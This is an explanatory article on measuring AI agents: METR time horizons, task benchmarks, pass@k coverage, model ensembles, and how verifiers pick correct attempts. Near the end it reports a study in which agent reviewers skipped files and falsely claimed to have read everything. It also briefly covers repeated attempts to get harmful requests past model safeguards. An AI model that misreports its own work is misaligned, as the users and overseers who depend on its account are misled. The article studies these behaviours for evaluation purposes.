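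| Length of task for a person | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.67) | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 17% | 24% |

GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and should succeed more often on long ones. METR's curve, which has a slightly different shape, gives an even higher success rate for nine-hour tasks. The 25-minute figure comes from that curve, so it can't show which of the last two columns is more accurate.

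An agent's hourly failure rate can fall over longer tasks even if the agent does not become more careful as it works. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and easier tasks make up a larger share of the successes as length increases. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on familiar work and 30 minutes on unfamiliar work, and faces equal numbers of both. It succeeds at 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. Each kind of work has a constant failure rate, but a single constant rate fitted to the two-hour result would predict only 20% success on four-hour tasks.

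METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. The agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon. If each of those tasks had carried the same 50% risk of failure, it would have done so on only one in 64. The formula with a falling rate therefore describes average success better than Ord's, but neither is much use for predicting the result of a particular job, which depends more on what kind of job it is.

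### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing them on tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and are asked to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

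Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5's original estimates, b works out at about 0.8, so doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate from 50% to about 36%. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

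For unattended work, the 80% horizon is often more useful than the 50% horizon, and it is much shorter. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about 30 seconds, while Ord's model gives two minutes.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as separate one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem and the work depends on remembering what has already failed.

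The people METR times on its tasks also know little about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might do it much faster. So an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced team member does in a day.

### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its announcement of the work, published under the same title (2025), METR concluded that agents seemed to struggle more with putting together a long series of actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps.

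In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows the new estimates for several leading models and later figures for two models from 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
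| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | wide |

Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, from about 2.3 hours to 3.6, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. This made progress look faster. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with every 165 days on the old ones.

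The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take that number literally, because the model could do nearly all the tasks and there were few long ones left to measure its limit. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

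In its next update, on 20 November 2026, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the update's title that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

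These figures agree with the older ones. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, it would reach about 36 hours ten months later, when Astra appeared. That rate is about tenfold growth a year, which in Ord's model would require cutting the rate of unrepaired failures by 90% a year.

### How far to trust the time horizon

Most of the human times in the November update are estimates. That was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If nobody has done a task, experts may expect it to take 40 hours when it would really take 20 or 80.

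*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the tasks equally raises or lowers every model's time horizon by the same factor. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

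METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed. Their failures suggest that the task is harder than the successful times indicate, and accounting for them lengthened the time horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, those tasks would look too short, especially at the top of the range, which would affect the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error.

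The choice of tasks may matter more than the timing. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them, perhaps because its developer was cautious about teaching it to hack. A company could therefore have lengthened its model's time horizon considerably by training it on such contests, without helping ordinary programmers much.

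METR's tasks are also neater than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. Its estimates for other fields grew at similar rates but started from very different levels. The trend is good evidence that agents are getting better at long, well-defined software tasks, but the number of hours METR estimates for a given model is a poor guide to which jobs it can do in a particular company.

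### Tests closer to whole jobs

In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. They can run the original any number of times and compare the results, much as in the ProgramBench tasks used to test Harness-of-Harness. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, a task Epoch AI thought would take a human engineer weeks. METR's estimate for the same model was only about 12 hours.

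To rebuild a program of that size, the agent has to divide the work into parts, choose a sensible order and keep the parts compatible. But it never has to decide what the program should do, because it can answer any such question within seconds by checking the original. This lets it find most of its mistakes soon after making them, which is probably why it managed a job so far beyond its measured time horizon.

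An agent improving a program that already works gets similar feedback. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reported on a test with 100 scientific programs, which agents had up to 12 hours to modify. Hidden tests then scored the results, and Opus 5.5 beat the expert's version on 86 of the programs. The 12-hour limit applies to the agent's running time, so it can't be compared with METR's figures. The result shows that agents can use a long run productively when they can measure each change.

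Using ordinary software through its screen requires a different skill, since the agent has to click, type and check what happened. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. If a typical task took 100 actions and the score were a simple success rate, Astra would make an unrepaired error about once every 310 actions, and Sol about once every 240. Much of the improvement was in speed. Astra still missed more than a quarter of the possible score, which is a lot for unsupervised office work.

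Agents do worse on the work that companies actually give them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general ability. The models may still have been useful, since work can be mostly right and fall short of that standard, but the best benchmark scores available were not enough for dependable work at Epoch AI. Poor planning may be one cause, and unfamiliarity with how the organization does things may be another.

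OpenAI has described a similar gap in *Research acceleration* (2026), its study of how agents affect its own research. Its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The investor Ramez Naam estimated the size of the gap using figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By his calculation, which Faisal reports, agents are 80% reliable on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's trend would suggest about 5 hours at Google and 11 hours at OpenAI, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

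Agents also complete some tasks longer than those short times. Udinmwen reports a 46% success rate on OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours. If agents succeed at 80% of 16-minute tasks, a constant failure rate per minute would put their success rate at only about 8% for three-hour tasks. The 80% and 46% figures may not cover exactly the same work, but together they suggest that many failures have little to do with task length.

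A slow buildup of small errors doesn't easily explain such failures. An employee's request may leave out something that all their colleagues know, or the agent may lack access to the right system. If so, an agent that makes fewer errors per step would still fail at many of the same tasks, and better instructions might help more.

### Planning without quick feedback

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

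METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But there were few tasks of this kind, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

A month earlier, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that one model planned experiments more efficiently than experts. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, but writes no code. A second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. Using the same second agent for every model separates planning ability from programming ability.

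Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who used the same programming agent under the same limits but had no AI help with planning. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt was the baseline.

The main measure is how much computing a planner needs to reach a given score, such as the best expert's final score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

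Among leading models, this efficiency in reaching a good solution had doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly a model reached it, doubled only every 14.6 months. Newer models also made better use of long runs. After the first 30 hours of computing, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved their solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models often settled on their first working idea and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

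More thinking between experiments seemed to help. In one variation, the harness let Opus 5.0 sit idle during an experiment only after it had written 200,000 tokens. The model used the time to read more widely, make numerical predictions of the results and set conditions for canceling an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more to run, although the interval around the efficiency estimate includes no improvement.

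The models had weaknesses that matter outside the benchmark too. The best human planners began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake a chance gain for a real improvement. It also often tested several changes in one experiment, while people usually tested one at a time. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, though none of the experts' solutions did either. Most of the better solutions combined published methods.

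TasteVal and METR's judgment tasks give such different results partly because of feedback. In TasteVal, scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score reliably predicts how the solution will do on the final test. A planner can therefore try an idea and drop it if it scores badly. A model has no comparable way to find out within minutes whether a new test of AI systems will be useful to researchers.

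Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scores on four of the problems. The planner knew only that its solution would be scored later, not how. Opus 5.0's efficiency dropped from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's dropped from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the scores while they worked. In almost every run, the models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the final test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

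This suggests that planning well includes finding a way to measure progress, and that newer models are better at this. But TasteVal gives the planner a definite problem even with the scores hidden, whereas in METR's task the model had to work out for itself what was worth measuring.

Other tests from late 2026 show that models can be good at one part of planning and poor at another. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus 5.5 took 35, so the longer runs brought no visible benefit.

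The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, so their difficulty was in picking out what mattered from a large number of records. A laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one, and each agent tried each task only once. Still, the scores are far below what one would expect from TasteVal, where a planner that chooses a poor experiment can learn from it and choose again, rather than having only one chance as in LabBench.

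Judging ideas before anyone has tried them is hard even for experts. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE, unrelated to TasteVal, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their disagreements limit how much we can learn from a model's score on such a test.

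*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading researcher but mostly failed to choose better questions. A programmer who leaves an agent to work overnight has usually already chosen the problem and supplied the tests, which leaves the agent the kind of work that models do better. Asking the agent to decide which feature users need next gives it a harder job, even if the code takes only an hour to write.

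## What many independent attempts can solve

An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will probably fail on its first attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Let p be its chance of success on one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

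pass@k for one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, and 44 give a 99% chance. Every further 22 attempts divide the remaining chance of failure by ten. Harder tasks need proportionally more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it takes about 230 to reach a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, and if each has no chance, no number of attempts is enough.

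The formula assumes that every attempt starts fresh and has the same chance of success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this excludes methods in which one attempt uses information from another. Attempts that do start fresh seem to fit the formula well. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed a small model's attempts at 500 mathematics problems across five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next.

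### Measuring coverage on a set of tasks

The coverage of a whole benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over its tasks, each with its own p. Nobody knows these chances exactly, so researchers have to estimate coverage from a limited number of runs. Making k attempts at each task and counting the tasks solved at least once would give a result that depends heavily on luck.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. It takes n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c:

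pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures. If an agent succeeds in two of five attempts, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 70%.

The simpler method of putting the measured success rate, c/n, into the formula for a single task gives a result that is too low on average. For example, a task with a true success rate of 50% has a pass@2 of 75%. In two attempts, the agent succeeds zero, one or two times with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The simpler method gives 0%, 75% or 100% for these outcomes, which averages 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages the correct 75%.

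The estimator can't calculate pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts made at each task, so measuring pass@100 takes at least 100 attempts per task. At $1.85 per attempt, a typical price for a strong agent in late 2026, this would cost over $46,000 for a benchmark of 250 tasks. Most tests of agents therefore make only three to eight attempts per task.

### Why the average success rate misleads

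Another shortcut, putting the average success rate for the whole benchmark into the formula, overestimates coverage. In *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to repair programs that they could both edit and operate through the screen. GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each of 29 repairs to games. It succeeded all three times on 10 tasks, twice on 6, once on 2 and never on 11.

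Its average success rate was 50.6%. If every task had that same chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would have solved 76% of the tasks and three would have solved 88%. The actual figures were lower, at 59.8% and 62.1%, because retries could help only on the eight tasks with mixed results. Bay and Yearick prove that estimating coverage from the average success rate gives too high a figure whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and that spreading the difficulties further apart can only increase the error.

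Astra's coverage rose from 37.9% (11 tasks) after the first attempt to 58.6% (17) after the second and 62.1% (18) after the third. The first attempt went unusually badly, which makes the first retry look more valuable than it usually would be. Averaged over every possible order of the attempts, coverage rose from 50.6% to 59.8% to 62.1%, so the first retry added nine percentage points rather than 21. Bad luck may not fully explain the poor first attempt, which solved only one of the eight tasks that some attempts solved and others didn't. A result like that would happen less than 1% of the time if all three attempts had the same chances. The other two models in the three-attempt test also did worse on their first attempts at the games, so something about the runs may have changed.

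### How a spread of difficulty slows the gains

On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the share of a benchmark still unsolved usually falls much more slowly. Early attempts solve the easy tasks, so later ones go increasingly to tasks with a very low chance of success.

In a simple example, the success rates of a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A task with success rate p has a (1 − p)^k chance of remaining unsolved after k independent attempts, and averaging this over all the tasks gives an unsolved share of 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts 10% of the tasks remain unsolved, and after 99 attempts 1% do. If every task had a 50% success rate instead, seven attempts would leave less than 1% unsolved.

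An even spread is one case of the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between zero and one. In this family, the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). A smaller α puts more tasks close to zero. The unsolved share after k attempts is:

unsolved share = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which makes the distribution add up to one. When k is large, the unsolved share roughly follows a power law, k^(−α), so multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed number always divides the share by about the same factor. All three benchmarks in the table have an average success rate of 50%.

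| Attempts | Every task at 50% | Even spread (α = β = 1) | More very easy and very hard tasks (α = β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% unsolved | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is twice as many when α is 1, four times when it is 0.5, and 16 times when it is 0.25.

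Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) developed this explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, after other researchers had found power laws in real results. They proved that a power law with exponent b appears only if the number of tasks whose success rate p is near zero follows p^(b − 1), so the hardest tasks alone determine the long-run rate. Their power law describes the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share once that share is small. They also tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that people had tried to get past models' safeguards. Failure fell exponentially on each item, while the overall results followed a power law. The exception was a Llama 3 model whose safeguards failed on every request within the permitted attempts. It had no nearly impossible items to slow the rise, and the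 attacks' success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

Kazdan and colleagues show that plotting the first few attempts on logarithmic axes and extending the line often predicts coverage badly, because the early part of the curve may not have reached its final slope. They fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each task and calculate coverage from that. They also use more of the attempts on the hardest tasks, since a task with a success rate of either 25% or 75% is almost certain to be solved within 100 attempts. Their predictions came closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts than those of earlier methods.

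Under a Beta distribution, no task has a success probability of exactly zero, so predicted coverage always approaches 100% eventually. If an agent has no chance of solving 10% of the tasks, coverage can never pass 90%, and a curve fitted to a few attempts may not show that limit.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Repeated attempts were already effective with early models. Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that OpenAI's first Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested several open-weight models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem.

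| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH (competition mathematics) | 27% | 98.4% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (faults in real software) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

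The Llama model's coverage on MATH was 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000, which is 126 of the 128 problems. So about 20 problems would typically go unsolved in 100 attempts but be solved within 10,000. With 100 times as many attempts, the unsolved share fell 11-fold, much as in the last column of the earlier table.

MATH solutions were graded only on the final answer, so some of these successes could have been lucky guesses. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to easier, grade-school problems that had been marked correct. More than 90% used sound reasoning. On the problems the model rarely solved, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four matched a mistake in the answer key. Luck probably played a small part on the grade-school problems, though it may have mattered more on the hardest MATH problems.

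The Pythia models, by contrast, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because their training data included less code.

Several attempts with a weak model could also be cheaper than one with a strong model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The advantage depended on the kind of work. With a fixed amount of computing, a small Llama model solved more mathematics problems than one almost nine times its size, but the larger model was nearly always better at competitive programming.

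### Consistent and erratic agents

Agents of late 2026 succeed much more often on the first try, and a few retries still help them. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted security flaws in 250 real software projects. The agents had to find and fix the flaws without being told what they were and without breaking anything else. Each agent made four attempts of up to an hour. The four leading agents had nearly the same pass@1, between 64.2% and 67.1%, but their pass@4 ranged from 72.8% to 79.2%.

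| Agent | Tasks solved every time | Sometimes | Never in four attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 92 | 66 | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

Astra solved 44 tasks on some attempts but not others. About half of its attempts at these tasks failed, so a single attempt missed about 22 tasks that four attempts would solve. Opus 5.5 had 66 such tasks, and a single attempt missed about 30 of them. When two agents have the same average, the more consistent one has more tasks that it always solves and more that it never solves, and retries don't help with either group.

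DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the least consistent results of the three models and gained the most from repeated attempts. Four attempts cost 16 cents and solved more tasks than one attempt with Opus 5.5, at less than a tenth of the price. The saving depends on having a cheap and reliable way to recognize the successful attempt. CWE-bench used hidden tests for this.

Most of the gain from repeated attempts comes early. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing rather than programming, Opus 5.5 solved 69% of the tasks with one attempt, 79% with two and 87% with eight.

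Consistency is more useful to someone who can make only one attempt or can't tell which attempt is right. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where agents worked on unfamiliar software projects, Astra earned full marks in all five attempts on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 did so on nine. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with Astra's 36. The contrast was even greater on the 507 office tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). With 20 attempts per task, Kimi K3 solved 94% of them at least once but only 18% every time, while Astra solved 47% every time. A company that processes the same kind of invoice every day would want Astra's consistency, but a programmer who needs one working fix for a difficult bug might prefer Kimi K3.

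Developers can make a model's attempts more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. For one early model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Training also affects how much attempts vary. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that with one way of mixing the training data, pass@1 kept improving as training continued, while pass@k for larger k rose at first and then fell sharply. A model has to commit to an approach before it's clear which will work, and training can make it choose the same one nearly every time. Another mix of data preserved more of the variety.

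### Mixing models

Different models can fail on different tasks. Of the 250 tasks in CWE-bench, Opus 5.5 solved 198, Muse Wonder solved 197 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 193, in four attempts each. The three models had only 159 solved tasks in common, and together they solved 226.

That comparison favors the mixture, because three models with four attempts each make 12 attempts, and Opus 5.5 might also have solved more tasks with 12. A Beta distribution fitted to its pass@1 and pass@4 predicts about 213 solved tasks after 12 attempts. The mixture cost about as much as 18 attempts with Opus 5.5, but the prediction for 18 is still only 217. These estimates are rough, and they are too high if Opus 5.5 has no chance on some of the tasks. Mixing therefore probably solved at least nine tasks that the same spending on Opus 5.5 would have missed.

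The formula for one task shows where this advantage comes from. If one model succeeds with probability p and another with probability q, a single attempt with each fails with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Two attempts with the first model fail with probability (1 − p)², and two with the second fail with probability (1 − q)². The mixed pair's chance of failure is lower than the average of those two by exactly:

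(p − q)² / 2

Mixing models helps most when their chances of solving a given task are far apart. Suppose two models each solve a different half of the tasks 80% of the time and never solve the other half. Two attempts with either model solve 48% of the tasks on average, but one attempt with each solves 80%. Mixing doesn't help if one model is worse at everything. If a strong model has an 80% chance on every task and a weak one has 20%, one attempt with each solves 84% on average, while two attempts with the strong model solve 96%.

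Models can have opposite strengths because they learned from different data or tend to choose different approaches. Refusals can also make their results differ. CWE-bench counted an attempt as a failure if the provider refused the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it. If a filter blocks the same task every time, repeating the attempt is useless, but another company's filter may allow it.

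A model with a lower overall score can still solve tasks that the best one misses. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test on scientific software, the best agent solved 57 of 85 tasks with one attempt at each, while 15 agents with one attempt each together solved 72. GPT-5.6 Terra scored lower overall but solved six tasks that the best agent missed. Some of the extra tasks may have been solved by luck, because the best agent would also have solved more than 57 if it had been given 15 attempts.

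An earlier paper, *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025), removed that kind of luck by testing ten small models with random sampling turned off, so rerunning a model would have produced the same code. Together, the models solved up to 83% more problems than the best one did alone. Current agents are far stronger than those models, so they leave less room for improvement.

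The gains from adding more models also shrink. All 11 agents in CWE-bench together solved 230 tasks. The eight agents outside the trio made 32 more attempts per task but added only four solved tasks to the trio's total.

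## How the correct attempt is recognized

A programmer can pay for many attempts but can merge only one. If one of ten attempts is correct, a perfect verifier always finds it, while a random choice finds it 10% of the time. The benchmarks described so far used hidden tests or an answer key to pick the correct attempt. A programmer with a new task has neither, so the value of extra attempts depends on how well some other check can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones.

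### What each kind of verifier misses

| Verifier | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Results on a fixed list of inputs | Any behavior that no test covers |
| Reference program | Agreement with an existing program | Inputs that nobody tries, and faults in the reference |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Mistakes in the statement it proves |
| Model judge | Anything it can read, including style and design | Files it skips, and mistakes it shares with the model that wrote the code |
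| Voting | Which answer is most common | Mistakes that most attempts share |
| Human review | Whether the code does what people want | Subtle faults, and most of the code if there is too much to read |

A reference program can check far more inputs than a person could write tests for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a benchmark task in which agents write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks. The verifier runs the original and the replacement on many kinds of network, compares the results, and checks that the replacement is at least 5,000 times as fast. This method works for rewrites and ports, but a new feature usually has no reference program to compare against.

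*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses proof checkers as its main example of a verifier with no false positives. If the checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid. But someone still has to state the right thing to prove. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

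Model judges can assess qualities that are hard to test, but they don't always read everything they're given. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they covered every file. A harness can catch this by comparing the files the judge opened with the files it was supposed to review.

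Using several judges adds less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which nine different judge models were worth only about two independent votes.

Human reviewers also miss problems. When Cognition audited fixes that open-source maintainers had already merged, it often found overlooked edge cases, and once a security vulnerability.

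### Retrying until something passes

Suppose an agent retries until the verifier accepts an attempt. Each attempt has a chance p of being correct. The verifier accepts every correct attempt, but also a share f of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- correct and accepted, with probability p
- wrong but accepted, with probability (1 − p)f
- wrong and rejected, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f)

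After a rejection, the agent starts again with the same chances. Only the first two results end the run, so the chance that the accepted solution is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger budget makes it more likely that some attempt will pass, but not that a passing attempt is correct. With p at 1% and f at 5%, the first pass takes about 17 attempts on average and is wrong 83% of the time. If the agent can't solve the task, the first pass takes about 20 attempts on average at the same f, and it is always wrong.

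Verifiers also reject correct solutions. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less of a problem, because the agent can keep trying until a correct solution passes. But the extra attempts also give wrong solutions more chances to pass first. If the verifier rejects half of the correct attempts, the 90% in the table drops to 81%.

Retries can also lower the average quality of accepted work across a set of tasks. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half of them and a 1% chance on the rest, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts.

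| Attempts allowed per task | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 11.3 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 21.8 |
| No limit | 56.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 |

The first few retries mostly finish the easier tasks. After that, nearly all attempts go to the harder ones, where a passing solution is usually wrong. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is four attempts, and 20 attempts are no better than one even if they cost nothing.

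Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real models on HumanEval, the 164 short problems on which OpenAI tested its first Codex model. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more false positives, mostly on problems with poor tests. As a result, some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When false positives were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. The problems were small and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the formula applies to any model.

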